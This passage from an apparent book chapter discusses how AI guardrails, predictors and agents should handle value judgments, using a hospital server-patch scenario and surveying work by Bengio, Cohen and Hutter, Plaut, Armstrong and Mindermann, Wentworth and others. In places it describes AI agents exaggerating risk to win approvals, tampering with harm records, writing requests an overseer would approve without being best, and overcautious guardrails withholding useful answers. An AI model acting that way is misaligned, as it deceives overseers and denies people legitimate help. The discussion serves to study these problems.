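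In 1996 the council revised its approach in *Understanding Risk*. Under the older approach, analysts would finish their work and then summarize it for whoever had to decide. The report recommended that officials, scientists and the people affected talk to each other throughout, starting with what the problem is and which harms to study. Their discussions would draw on the analysis so far and guide the next round.

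A standard example from risk research shows how values can affect which facts get reported. Between 1950 and 1970, deaths in American coal mining fell per million tons of coal but rose slightly per thousand miners, so whether mining became safer depends on the measure. A mining company and a miners' union would probably have asked for different figures, and an analyst who picked one before hearing from both had already taken a side, perhaps without meaning to.

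The 1996 arrangement is the better model for the hospital. The officer can't hold a public discussion on the night of the patch, but the hospital can hold one beforehand with nurses and patients about which outcomes every request must report. The agent would still supply the forecasts, but people would have helped choose which outcomes it forecasts.

### Voting on values, betting on beliefs

The American economist Robin Hanson proposed a much sharper division, which he called futarchy. Its slogan is to vote on values but bet on beliefs. Voters would elect representatives, who would define a measure of national welfare, such as economic output with additions for leisure, health and the environment. A proposal would become law when betting markets clearly estimated that it would raise this measure.

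The markets use conditional bets. Some traders bet on what welfare will be if the policy passes, and get their money back if it doesn't. Others bet on what welfare will be if the policy is rejected, and get their money back if it passes. The difference between the two prices is the market's estimate of the policy's effect. Traders who know something relevant can profit from it, so the prices should combine scattered knowledge that no committee has.

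The hospital's board could run a small futarchy by fixing the weight *w* for a delayed appointment and letting traders forecast each plan's total cost. If the forecasts matched the agent's figures, the result would be Plan A at a weight of 5 and Plan B at a weight of 20, the same choices the two officers made. The traders would supply only forecasts, because the board would already have made the trade-off by fixing *w*.

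One objection is that people can't write such a formula well. A welfare measure has to list and weigh every outcome that matters before anyone sees the proposals, but people often find out what they care about only when a particular case forces them to choose. Any outcome the formula omits gets a weight of zero in every decision until somebody adds it.

Rich traders might also move the price to get the law they want. Hanson replies that a manipulator who pushes the price away from the truth offers easy profits to anyone who pushes it back. This is persuasive for large markets with many informed traders, but less so for a market on a minor rule that few people pay attention to.

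A third objection concerns cause and effect. Suppose the hospital's managers patch immediately only when they have private warning of an attack:

| Kind of night | Breach risk if the hospital patches | Breach risk if it waits | What managers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack under way | 2% | 10% | Patch |
| Quiet | 0.2% | 1% | Wait |

Traders who know the managers' habit but can't see the warnings would price the risk at 2% if the hospital patches and 1% if it waits. Patching would look twice as dangerous as waiting, though it cuts the risk by four fifths on either kind of night. The distortion shrinks if the price alone decides and nobody acts on private information, but real officials often have private information. This is a failure to estimate the facts correctly, which is what futarchy is supposed to do best.

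### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Futarchy gives the forecasting to a market. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, would give it to Scientist AI, a system that makes predictions and pursues no goals. One part of the system generates theories that explain the data, and another uses the theories to answer questions, with a probability attached to each answer. The paper proposes using it to help human researchers and as a guardrail for AI agents. When an agent proposed an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of various harms, and the guardrail would allow or block the action according to "our risk tolerances", which people would supply.

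This only helps if the probabilities are honest. Most AI models learn from text in which people boast, lie and push for what they want, and many are then trained to give answers that people approve of. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to remove both influences.

They first sort the training data into factual observations (measurements, proofs and the outputs of programs) and communication acts, which record that a particular source claimed something. For example, they record the Flat Earth Society's statement that the Earth constantly accelerates upward only as a claim the society made in 2025. The predictor must then treat the truth of a claim as one possible explanation of why somebody made it, and use the rest of the data to estimate the probability that the claim is true.

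If the hospital's software vendor advertised that "this patch never crashes servers", the predictor would learn that the vendor wrote those words. It would also have to estimate how likely they were to be true, and crash reports from other hospitals would lower that estimate. If the officer asks about the patch, she should get the estimate, not text that imitates the advertisement.

Value judgments are sorted the same way. The predictor can't test "red is the best color" as a claim about the world, so the statement is recorded only as something somebody said. "Torture is wrong" is treated the same way, because people who disagree about whether moral claims can be true still agree that somebody made one. Bengio and colleagues say that if such claims are true or false, their system is not guaranteed to find the moral truth. The officer could therefore learn from the predictor what the hospital's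 board has said about privacy, but an estimate that privacy matters more than prompt care would come with no guarantee of being right.

The other step is to train the predictor to match the probabilities that a fixed set of data supports, and never to reward it for what happens after someone uses its answers. An agent rewarded for every breach avoided might learn to exaggerate the risk so that officers approved more patches. The designers call a predictor without this incentive "disinterested." The guardrail accounts for the consequences of a mistake later, so they shouldn't change the estimates.

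The 2026 paper proves a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor anyway. The chance is at most one number multiplied by another:

- the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained predictors that are about equally inaccurate;
- the most that training can multiply that share.

The argument for a small first number is that serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 conversation turns with each of 100 users. If only 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000. They stress that real errors needn't be independent, and that neither number can be computed directly in practice. The proof also doesn't cover honest mistakes from too little data or misuse by people.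 It gives a reason to expect honest forecasts if its assumptions hold, but those assumptions still need testing.

### How cautious should the estimate be?

The limit on predicted harm comes from an earlier paper by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They imagine a committee of wise people, each with a theory that fits the evidence. One of the theories is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee uses the highest estimate of risk among its members, it can be sure that the true risk is no higher.

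Some theories are more plausible than others, so the method gives each one a probability and updates it as data arrive. Suppose the hospital has three theories about what happens if it waits for the weekend:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of a breach under it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is looking for this flaw | 70% | 1% |
| A few groups are scanning for it | 25% | 4% |
| An attacker is already inside the network | 5% | 26% |

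The ordinary estimate is the average weighted by probability, which is the agent's 3%. The paper offers two more cautious ones.

One method multiplies the two figures in each row and uses the theory with the largest product. The products are 0.7%, 1% and 1.3%, so the hospital should act as if the risk were 26%. Given enough independent observations, this estimate is at least as high as the true risk.

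The other method is for data that aren't independent. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and the theories above it. It then uses the highest risk among the theories it kept. The scanning theory's share is 25 out of 95 percentage points, about 26%, and the intruder theory's is 5 out of 100, or 5%.

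| α | Theories kept | Risk used |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Nobody looking | 1% |
| 0.1 | Nobody looking, groups scanning | 4% |
| 0.04 | All three | 26% |

With a limit of 5%, the guardrail would let the hospital wait under the first two settings but not the last, though the evidence is the same. The choice of α depends on how sure one wants to be. For a 95% guarantee that the true theory is always among those kept, α has to be below 5% of that theory's starting probability. If the theory started at 10%, α has to be below 0.005. The guarantee fails if the true theory isn't on the list.

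Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a game in which a program repeatedly picks one of ten options with unknown payoffs. A payoff above a certain level causes an explosion and ends the game. They meant the game to resemble a case where a user's goal, such as profit, conflicts with safety. They ran 10,000 games of up to 25 moves at each setting of α. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rejected few moves and explosions were frequent. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so the program rarely exploded and earned little. Settings in between did about as well as the ordinary average, sometimes earning less and exploding more, and sometimes the reverse.

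For comparison, the paper included a guardrail that was given the true risk of every move. It kept explosions near zero when its limit was strict, but explosions were common when it allowed a 10% risk per move, because 25 such moves carry a 93% chance of an explosion. A guardrail with perfect facts can therefore prevent nearly all explosions or offer almost no protection, depending on a limit that the facts don't supply.

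### When the guardrail withholds an answer

In the 2026 design, the system withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by a set limit or more, compared with withholding it. The log-odds of an event are the logarithm of its odds, which are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

| Chance of harm if withheld | If released | Rise in log-odds | With a limit of 1 |
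|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3% | 1.82 | Withhold |
| 20% | 30% | 0.54 | Release |

In 1,000 similar cases, releasing the answer would add 25 harms in the first row and 100 in the second, yet the guardrail blocks only the first. A limit on the log-odds scale tightly restricts answers that make a rare harm several times more likely, but leaves more room for answers that add to a common one. That may be right for catastrophes, where each doubling matters, but it would be an odd rule for delayed appointments. The officer could easily mistake the choice of scale for a technical detail.

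Small increases in risk also compound. If fifty answers each raise the odds of the same harm by a tenth, the odds become about 117 times as high, and a chance of 0.01% becomes about 1.2%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for everything the system does while it is in use, which they call a "normative certification threshold fixed by the designer". They acknowledge that a working system would need a way to divide that limit among individual answers.

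### The value judgments that remain

All three papers leave the same questions to people, though they handle them differently:

| Question | Bengio and colleagues, 2024 | Bengio and colleagues, 2025 | Bengio and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as harm? | Assume that somebody has specified it, possibly in ordinary language | Doubt that anyone can formally define right and wrong without listing every case | Say that people must decide, and leave the decision open |
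| Where does the limit lie? | Compare several limits without choosing one | Appeal to society's risk tolerances | Leave it to the designer |
| What if interpretations of harm conflict? | Give each interpretation a probability | Warn that AI agents can exploit ambiguous goals | Give each a probability and lean towards withholding |
| How much benefit is worth giving up? | Show the trade-off in the game and call overcaution an open problem | Want to reduce unacceptable risks while ideally keeping the benefits | Measure only added harm, and set aside cases where withholding is itself risky |

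The definition of harm does the most work. In the 2026 design, harm is a single event that either happens or doesn't, and the designer describes it in words. Suppose the hospital's guardrail judges a proposal to patch tonight, with waiting as the alternative:

| What the designer calls harm | Chance if the hospital patches | Chance if it waits | Verdict on patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| A breach exposes records | 0.5% | 3% | Allow |
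| Patients' appointments are delayed | Almost 100% | Almost 0% | Block |
| Either of these | Almost 100% | 3% | Block |

The predictor can be honest and accurate in every row. But because harm is a yes-or-no event, one late eye test counts as much as 200 late cancer scans unless the designer writes a number into the description. That number works like a weight. For example, "more than 150 delays" would allow the faster patch, which has 80 delays, and block the slower one.

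Bengio and colleagues don't resolve how to choose the right harmful event, which they call an "important and very difficult normative question". They think a definition that held up against a system trying hard to get round it might already solve the problem of aligning AI with human goals. They say their own definition needn't be that good because the predictor isn't trained to avoid the harm, so the definition affects only the guardrail and their analysis of it. This is an advantage over writing the definition into an agent's goals. But the paper also requires training to give substantial weight to questions about the chosen harm, so the definition influences which forecasts the system learns to make most carefully, much as how serious a mistake would be influences how long to keep testing in Rudner's account.

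Records of harm create another difficulty. Bengio and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper that "harm occurred" and "somebody recorded harm" fit the data equally well as long as the records are accurate. A system that learns the second might not count an unlogged breach as a breach. If α is small enough, the guardrail takes both interpretations into account, and Bengio and colleagues suggest that it could then avoid tampering with the records, if tampering itself counts as harm.

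When the wording is ambiguous, the 2026 design spreads its probability over the possible meanings. Suppose the board's rule is only "avoid harm to patients", and the predictor gives 70% to the reading that harm means exposed records and 30% to the reading that it also includes delays. The chance of harm from patching is then about 30%, compared with 3% from waiting, and a guardrail with a log-odds limit of 1 would block the patch. It would do so at any probability above about 7% for the broader reading. This caution about what the board meant leaves the hospital with a higher risk of a breach.

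Probabilities are a reasonable way to handle doubt about what the board meant, because there may be a correct answer. They are less suitable when two board members want different things. Each member knows what she means, so assigning 70% to one view and 30% to the other amounts to giving the members unequal votes.

The guardrail also ignores what people lose when it withholds an answer, unless the definition of harm includes that loss. If two answers raise the risk equally, it treats them alike even if one would help a thousand patients and the other none. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding is the careful option and that nothing happens by default. They say that cases where doing nothing is risky need a separate analysis, and that an agent then needs a conservative fallback action. The hospital is such a case, because doing nothing carries a 3% chance of a breach. The officer has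 to decide whether patching or waiting is the conservative fallback.

Forecasting sometimes involves choosing an outcome. If a trusted system announces that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail. If it announces that the bank is sound, they may leave their money in and the bank may survive. Both forecasts could prove accurate, so accuracy can't determine which one to publish. The 2026 paper leaves the choice to the program around the predictor and requires that program to follow explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with less predicted harm. This rule is sensible, but it makes the forecaster responsible for what happens to the bank.

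### Values laundering

These designers are open about the choices they leave to people. An organization that installs the system may be less open, and a message such as "Blocked: predicted harm exceeds limit" looks like a measurement. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) calls this danger "values laundering", meaning that value choices are hidden behind an appearance of algorithmic neutrality. Caputo notes that people have described scientific advice to politicians in the same way. A risk assessor who reports "100 cancers" without mentioning the assumption behind the number would be an example.

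Caputo sorts the decisions of government agencies into three types:

| Type of decision | Example | What AI could do, in his view |
|---|---|---|
| Many similar cases under fairly clear rules | Whether an applicant meets the legal definition of disability | Help match facts to the rules, flag unusual cases and explain refusals |
| Technical rules based on large bodies of evidence | Air quality standards, drug approvals | Make the evidence easier to understand and check, without replacing expert judgment |
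| Prominent choices between competing values | Privacy against security, drug safety against patients' access | Show what the choice is and who would win or lose, but not make it |

For the last type, Caputo argues that the decision needs democratic legitimacy, which no technical system can supply, however capable. The argument is about authority, so better forecasts would not weaken it.

Sorting decisions by type helps show where to put human attention, but a single decision can belong to more than one type. Caputo's description of technical rules includes deciding how much cost a reduction in risk justifies. Even the disability office has to choose between refusing more people who qualify and paying more people who don't. A request to patch servers looks like routine maintenance, so an organization that sorted its decisions by appearance would leave it to the machine, including the choice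 between privacy and prompt care. The officer would do better to look for the part of each request that depends on values than to ask what type the request is.

Caputo's discussion of cost-benefit analysis describes what she should look for. Such an analysis depends on assumptions about the value of a life and the discount rate, which reduces the value of benefits that arrive later. Take an invented rule that costs $300 million now and prevents 100 deaths in thirty years, with each life valued at $10 million:

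| Discount rate | Value today of the lives saved | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | About $552 million | Adopt |
| 7% | About $131 million | Reject |

The verdict changes at a rate of about 4.1%. A report that gave only "costs exceed benefits" would hide a judgment about how much future deaths matter. Caputo suggests that AI tools could instead show legislators which assumptions a conclusion depends on and how it would change under different ones. An agent could do the same for the officer by reporting that patching tonight is better if she considers one delayed appointment less bad than 12.5 exposed records.

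He also warns that whoever controls the explaining tool could stress the benefits and play down the drawbacks without lying. His remedies include a legal duty to present credible alternatives with the strongest arguments for them, and independent checks on samples of what the tool tells people. Both would catch some of the omissions that checking one sentence at a time misses. They would also take time, and Caputo himself complains that accumulated procedure has made government slow. He says that changing one number, the American limit on fine particles in the air, recently took three years and drew 700,000 comments. People may also ignore a clear explanation. Caputo concedes that legislators may prefer to leave hard choices to an agency and blame it afterwards, and a hospital board could treat its security officer, or her AI agent, the same way.

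## Can an AI learn the overseer's weights instead of asking?

An AI agent could predict the officer's choice instead of asking her to make it. How much weight she gives a delayed appointment is a fact about her, just as the length of the patch is a fact about the servers, and an agent that can forecast breaches can try to forecast her choices too. She can test that forecast by making the choice herself and comparing, which she can't do with the 3%. If this works, the weight becomes a claim she can check like any other. This is probably the strongest objection to the view that a person must still do the weighing once the facts are checked.

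The agent can learn something about her weight from her past approvals. An officer with a steady weight patches when the break-even weight is above hers and waits when it is below. Suppose she waited in March, when the break-even weight was 8, and patched in June, when it was 15. Her weight is then between 8 and 15, and so is tonight's break-even weight of 12.5, so the agent can't tell what she would do. If she also waited in August, when it was 13, her weight is above 13, and the agent can predict that she will wait tonight.

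Such a predictor's mistakes would often do little harm. It is most likely to be wrong when the officer's weight is close to the break-even weight, and then the two plans are nearly equal by her own standards. If the agent wrongly patches, an officer whose weight is 13 loses the equivalent of only 100 exposures. An officer whose weight is 20 loses the equivalent of 1,500, but her choice is easier to predict.

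The argument from Hume doesn't rule out predicting the officer's weights. But an agent that has seen only a few of her choices must sometimes stop predicting and let her decide.

### Handing over when the worst case looks bad

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealized agent that does this. It receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each step and has a mentor, a person or a trusted program that can choose an action for it. At each step the agent proceeds as follows:

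1. It holds many theories of how the world works, each with a probability that it updates as evidence arrives.
2. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps the top ones until their combined probability exceeds a set level, β.
3. It finds the plan that does best under the least favourable theory it kept. The expected reward of that plan is its pessimistic value.
4. It draws one theory of the world and one theory of the mentor's behaviour at random, according to their probabilities, and works out how well the mentor would do if both were true.
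5. It hands over if the mentor's figure beats the pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero.

If the pessimistic value is 0.4, the mentor's figure is 0.8, and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the agent hands over 20% of the time.

The level β sets how cautious the agent is. In the guardrail example, the three theories about the hospital's flaw have probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5% and imply breach risks of 1%, 4% and 26%. If patching leaves a 0.5% chance of a breach under all three and a delay counts as 5 exposures, the expected harm from patching is equivalent to 1,500 exposures. With β at 0.6, the agent keeps only the first theory, under which the expected harm from waiting is 1,000, so it waits. With β at 0.9, it also keeps the second, under which the expected harm from waiting is 4,000, so it patches.

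Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run such an agent does at least as well as its mentor, and that the chance of its asking falls towards zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has never happened before. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it. For any such event, there is a theory that matches the true one until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until then, both theories fit the evidence equally well, so the evidence can't rule out the pessimistic one. If β is close enough to 1, the agent keeps that theory, predicts no reward from causing the event, and does something else. If every option looks that bad, it defers to its mentor.

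The guarantee depends on the probability the agent initially gives the gloomy theory. If that is 0.1%, a β of 0.9999 guarantees at least a 90% chance that the agent never causes the event on its own initiative. The full agent's calculations are intractable except with very simple theories, and Cohen and Hutter offer the agent as a model for practical approximations.

The theorem applies to every unprecedented event, good or bad. If the hospital has never delayed 200 appointments in one night, a very pessimistic agent will probably leave that step to the officer, even if she would think it well worth taking. Following precedent can therefore replace knowing her weights only where the precedents match them.

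The agent's weights come from the reward, not from the mentor's choices. Cohen and Hutter give the example of a mentor who flips a fair coin to choose heads or tails, where heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns half as much. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time because it pursues the reward instead of copying the mentor. Whoever issues the reward has already decided how much heads is worth compared with tails, and a hospital would have to decide how much records are worth compared with appointments.

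### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) remove the reward signal. Their agent learns only from seeing what the mentor would do when it asks, so her actions are its only evidence of her priorities.

Most theories of learning assume that an agent can try everything and make up for its mistakes later. Plaut and colleagues point out that a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. They give an example with two untried actions, where one leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent can't safely find out which is which on its own, but a mentor can show it.

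Their agent asks its mentor when a situation is unfamiliar. It picks an action, then finds the most similar earlier situation in which it asked and the mentor chose that action. If the two situations differ too much, it asks. This method assumes that an action the mentor chose in one situation will work about as well in a similar one, which is called local generalization. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably call for the same treatment.

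Plaut and colleagues prove that, over time, the agent's average shortfall compared with the mentor and the fraction of steps on which it asks both go to zero. The guaranteed fall in questions is slow when situations differ in many ways. If *n* numbers describe a situation, the bound on questions over *T* steps grows like *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). Over a million steps, leaving out constant factors, the bound is about 32,000 questions when *n* is 1 and about 534,000 when *n* is 10. An agent that asked on half of its steps would hardly replace the mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with recorded decisions could improve the bound a great deal.

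Another difficulty for a hospital is that deciding which nights are similar can involve a value judgment. Two nights with 200 delays and a 3% chance of a breach look identical if the agent compares only those figures, but many officers would choose differently if one night's appointments were eye tests and the other's were chemotherapy. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that a crude description of a situation can break their assumption, and that detecting unfamiliar situations reliably is still an open problem. Their agent doesn't need to know why two nights differ, but its measure of distance has to reflect the differences that matter to the officer.

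They also measure the agent's success against the mentor's, and the mentor may be far from perfect. An agent that learns from a careless officer and exactly reproduces her carelessness has a shortfall of zero.

### What an approval says about the approver

The officer's choice of tonight's plan shows whether her weight is above or below 12.5 if she thought about both outcomes, but it shows very little if she pressed the button at 3 a.m. without reading past the first line.

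Suppose the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that her weight is 5 and a 30% chance that it is 20. It recommends Plan A and she approves. An officer who has read the request approves only if her weight is 5, and one who hasn't read it approves whatever the agent recommends. The agent can then update its estimate with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence:

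| Chance that she read the request | Chance that her weight is 5, after she approves |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 40% | About 80% |
| 0% | 70% |

An agent that wrongly assumes the officer always reads the request becomes certain of her weight after one approval. It then has no reason to ask again, and each later approval she gives without reading seems to confirm its prediction. A refusal is much better evidence, since only an officer who read the request would refuse.

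An agent should learn more by handing the choice to a mentor, as in Cohen and Hutter's design, than by asking for approval, because the mentor has to pick an action herself instead of accepting a suggestion. But she still has to understand the situation. Cohen and Hutter warn that in earlier designs, where a mentor watches an agent and steps in, she may fail to recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if she would never do anything so complicated herself. The agent then can't learn from her silence whether she minds the disaster.

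### How much is a question worth?

Asking also takes the officer's time, so the agent needs a way to tell whether the answer would be worth the interruption. Decision theory calls the expected benefit the value of information. Take the same 70% and 30%, and measure the gain from patching instead of waiting in exposures avoided, after subtracting the cost of the 200 delays:

| | Her weight is 5 (70%) | Her weight is 20 (30%) | Expected gain |
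|---|---|---|---|
| Patch without asking | 1,500 | −1,500 | 600 |
| Wait without asking | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then do what she prefers | 1,500 | 0 | 1,050 |

If the agent doesn't ask, it should patch, for an expected gain of 600. Asking first raises the expected gain to 1,050, because the agent avoids the loss if her weight turns out to be 20. Asking is worth 450 exposures.

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built this calculation into AI agents that help users with tasks. The agent uses a language model to assign probabilities to what the user might want, simulates the answers to several possible questions, and estimates how much each answer would improve its final choice. It asks the question with the largest benefit after subtracting a penalty for asking, and acts when no question's benefit exceeds the penalty. The researchers tested the method on a guessing game,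 medical diagnosis, choosing flights, and online shopping with details missing from the request. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

An agent that relies on confidence alone would treat a 70% guess about an animal and a 70% guess about a disease alike. Dong and colleagues' method asks more readily when a mistake would be serious, which is what the hospital needs. But the researchers themselves decided how serious each mistake was, making a correct diagnosis worth 10 points and a correct animal identification worth 1.

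That scale matters more than it seems to. Here is the hospital's calculation again, measured in delayed appointments:

| | Her weight is 5 (70%) | Her weight is 20 (30%) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch without asking | 300 | −75 | 187.5 |
| Wait without asking | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then do what she prefers | 300 | 0 | 210 |

Asking is now worth 22.5 delays. Suppose the interruption is as bad as 30 delays. Measured in delays, the agent shouldn't ask. Measured in exposures, the interruption is as bad as 150 exposures if her weight is 5 and 600 if it is 20, for an expected 285. That is less than the 450 exposures that asking is worth, so the agent should ask.

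The two answers differ because a weight is only a ratio. A weight of 20 could mean she minds delays a lot or exposures very little. Counting in exposures assumes an exposure is equally bad whichever weight is hers, so a high weight means delays are very bad and a mistake would be serious. Counting in delays assumes a delay is equally bad either way, so a high weight means exposures matter very little and a mistake would be less serious.

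The unit can even change the plan. If the agent thought there was a 60% chance that her weight was 20, it would wait when counting in exposures and patch when counting in delays. The unit also matters to an agent that considers both weights possible and chooses the plan with the less harmful worst case. In exposures, the worst case is 4,500 for patching and 3,000 for waiting, so it waits. In delays, the worst case is 300 for patching and 600 for waiting, so it patches.

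The officer's past choices between records and appointments can't show which unit is right, because they reveal only the ratio between her two weights. The agent could use a third unit, such as minutes of her time, since asking takes up her time. But that assumes a minute matters equally to her whichever weight is hers. An agent could instead run the calculation in several units and ask whenever the results differ, which at least leaves the choice of unit to a person.

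Several agents may also want the same person's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that can search for a missing detail, ask a shared human, or do other work. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the hospital's board once wrote down a weight, and that each search of its minutes has a 50% chance of finding the entry if it exists. The first search has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 21% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 14% chance, so at some point the agent should stop searching and ask.

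Wang and colleagues prove that an agent's uncertainty isn't enough to determine when it should ask. An agent with other work to do can be better off asking early, since the human can answer while it works. Which question the human should answer first depends on all the questions waiting, so tasks can't be ranked separately. The researchers propose a rule based on how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. Across 864 simulated cases, its average cost was within 0.07% of the lowest possible and 18% to 31% lower than that of three common rules.

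Their model assumes that the human's answers are correct. This is reasonable in their example, where an agent needs to know which time zone defines a business day and the manager knows what she wants in her own report. But an officer who has never weighed records against appointments may give different numbers on different days. The model also takes the urgency of each task as given, so somebody must already have decided how urgent the hospital's servers are compared with everything else in her queue.

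### Values and mistakes can look the same

An agent may still need to ask the officer, however much of her behaviour it has seen. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even an agent that could perfectly predict what a person will do in every situation couldn't work out what she values.

The difficulty is that people make mistakes. To get from behaviour to values, the agent needs a theory of how the person turns values into actions, including her errors, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner. Suppose an officer always patches when the break-even weight is 12.5. All of these explanations predict the same clicks:

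| What she values | Her planner |
|---|---|
| A delay counts as 5 exposures | She chooses well |
| A delay counts as 20 exposures | She never pictures what a delay means for a patient |
| Nothing | She presses whichever button comes first |
| As many breaches as possible | She does the opposite of what would serve her goals |

Every set of values fits the officer's behavior, because any values can be paired with a planner that ignores them and produces exactly what the officer does.

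Scientists often handle this kind of problem by choosing the simplest explanation, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Any explanation has to reproduce the officer's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The silly explanations come close to that minimum, because they consist of her behaviour plus a short instruction such as "she wants whatever she does". A sensible explanation is longer because it has to describe her values and her particular biases separately. Reversing both the values and the planner, as in the last row of the table, adds almost nothing to the length.

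Armstrong and Mindermann admit that the argument depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, a term nobody has defined precisely. The conclusion still seems hard to avoid. They describe it as an instance of Hume's point, with "what she does" in place of "is" and "what she values" in place of "ought".

Asking her doesn't solve the problem either. Her answers are also behaviour, and she may misjudge her own priorities or say what sounds responsible. To trust what she says when rested over what she clicks at 3 a.m., the agent needs a premise about her values or her errors that observation can't supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. They think people share many such assumptions, since people regularly judge each other irrational and often agree about it. An agent that used the shared assumptions would probably do well in ordinary cases, but learning her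 weights this way would still rely on human judgment, because the assumptions come from people.

So both of the objector's options have a drawback. The agent can predict what the officer will click, and she can check those predictions, but they will repeat her mistakes. Or it can try to infer the weight behind her clicks, which would let it correct her mistakes, but no amount of watching her will confirm that it has found the right weight.

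### Judging a world from a few pictures

Even an officer who reasons perfectly can approve something she would hate if the request doesn't show it. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay by the AI researcher John Wentworth, describes an AI that shows a person snapshots of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in a distant country. She can't examine a whole world, so she will probably miss the genocide unless the AI already treats it as important enough to point out. She would then rank that world about equal to one without the genocide, though she would much prefer the second.

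The nurses' overtime was a small example of this. If an officer approves Plan C without being told about the 240 extra hours, her approval doesn't show how much she cares about nurses' time. An agent that learns from her approvals could still conclude that she gives nurses' time no weight, and then leave overtime out of every later request.

Wentworth claims that people care about things as they conceive them, and that some of those things never appear in anything they can observe. The officer cares about her patients' privacy, and the agent counts opened files. Suppose an intruder copies 100,000 encrypted records that nobody can read today but somebody might read in twenty years. She may never have considered whether those patients have lost their privacy. The agent may understand encryption much better than she does and still have no fact about her to look up. It could ask her, but it would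 have to know that its categories no longer matched hers.

According to *the pointers problem distilled*, a short summary of the idea, an AI trained only on people's rankings ends up serving their estimates of what they value, so suffering that nobody can see counts as acceptable. A companion essay, *The Pointers Problem*, adds that a perfect model of human judgment wouldn't fix this, because an AI searching for the option a person would rate highest finds the one that looks best to her, which may not be the best one. An agent that could perfectly predict the officer's approvals could also write whichever request she would approve.

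Her record also covers only a small part of what she cares about. The philosopher de Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem in the workshop paper *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. People's actions can't show everything they care about, so an AI has to predict the rest from a limited sample. An officer who has weighed records against appointments a hundred times may never have weighed either against the safety of a newborn on a ventilator.

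### How well can anyone predict another person's priorities?

In 2012 Albert Mulley, Chris Trimble and Glyn Elwyn argued that doctors often misjudge what their patients want, and called the error a silent misdiagnosis. In one study they cited, doctors believed that 71% of patients with breast cancer counted keeping the breast among their top priorities, but only 7% of patients did. The doctors knew the disease and the treatments well but were wrong about the patients' weights, and more accurate survival data wouldn't have corrected that error.

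Families find it hard too. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people deciding for a patient misrepresented the patient's wishes in about a third of cases. Bioethicists have suggested that software could do better. In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor" that would use surveys of similar people to estimate what an unconscious patient would want. More recent proposals would have a language model learn from the patient's own writing.

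Sim and colleagues built a prototype called ACPAgent, based on the language model GPT-4o, and tried it in workshops with 15 people in Singapore, all aged 40 or over. Participants told the agent about their preferences and were then asked, in five scenarios, whether they would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. In the first scenario they had a treatable infection, and later ones included incurable cancer with a year or two to live, being confined to bed after chemotherapy, and having weeks left to live while relatives disagreed about what to do. The agent and the participants agreed 86.7% of the time.

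The agent's agreement with participants is higher than the two thirds or so that human proxies achieve, but the two figures aren't comparable. The participants had just told the agent what they wanted, while a family member may be recalling a conversation from years ago. The agent also has to beat a program that gives everyone the most common answer. That program could score well without knowing anything about the person if nearly everyone wants resuscitation after an infection and nearly everyone refuses it in the last weeks of life. A study of 15 people imagining their own deaths can justify testing the agent further, but it doesn't establish that the agent would be right about a patient who is dying.

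The participants disagreed about what the agent should be for. Some wanted it to help them work out their own wishes, others wanted a teaching tool, and others wanted it to speak for them, either with a human signing off or in disputes over their wishes. Sim and colleagues favour an advocate that learns a person's values over time. They also point out that people tend not to revise their care plans, so an agent trained once could go on representing wishes that the person has since dropped.

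Six of the 15 could not name anyone they trusted to decide for them. If someone in that position loses consciousness, the alternative to a prediction may be a stranger's guess, and a predictor that is right more often than the stranger seems clearly preferable. The value of asking the person doesn't affect this comparison, because they can no longer answer. The hospital's officer is different because the agent can reach her by phone.

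### What she would choose if she thought it over

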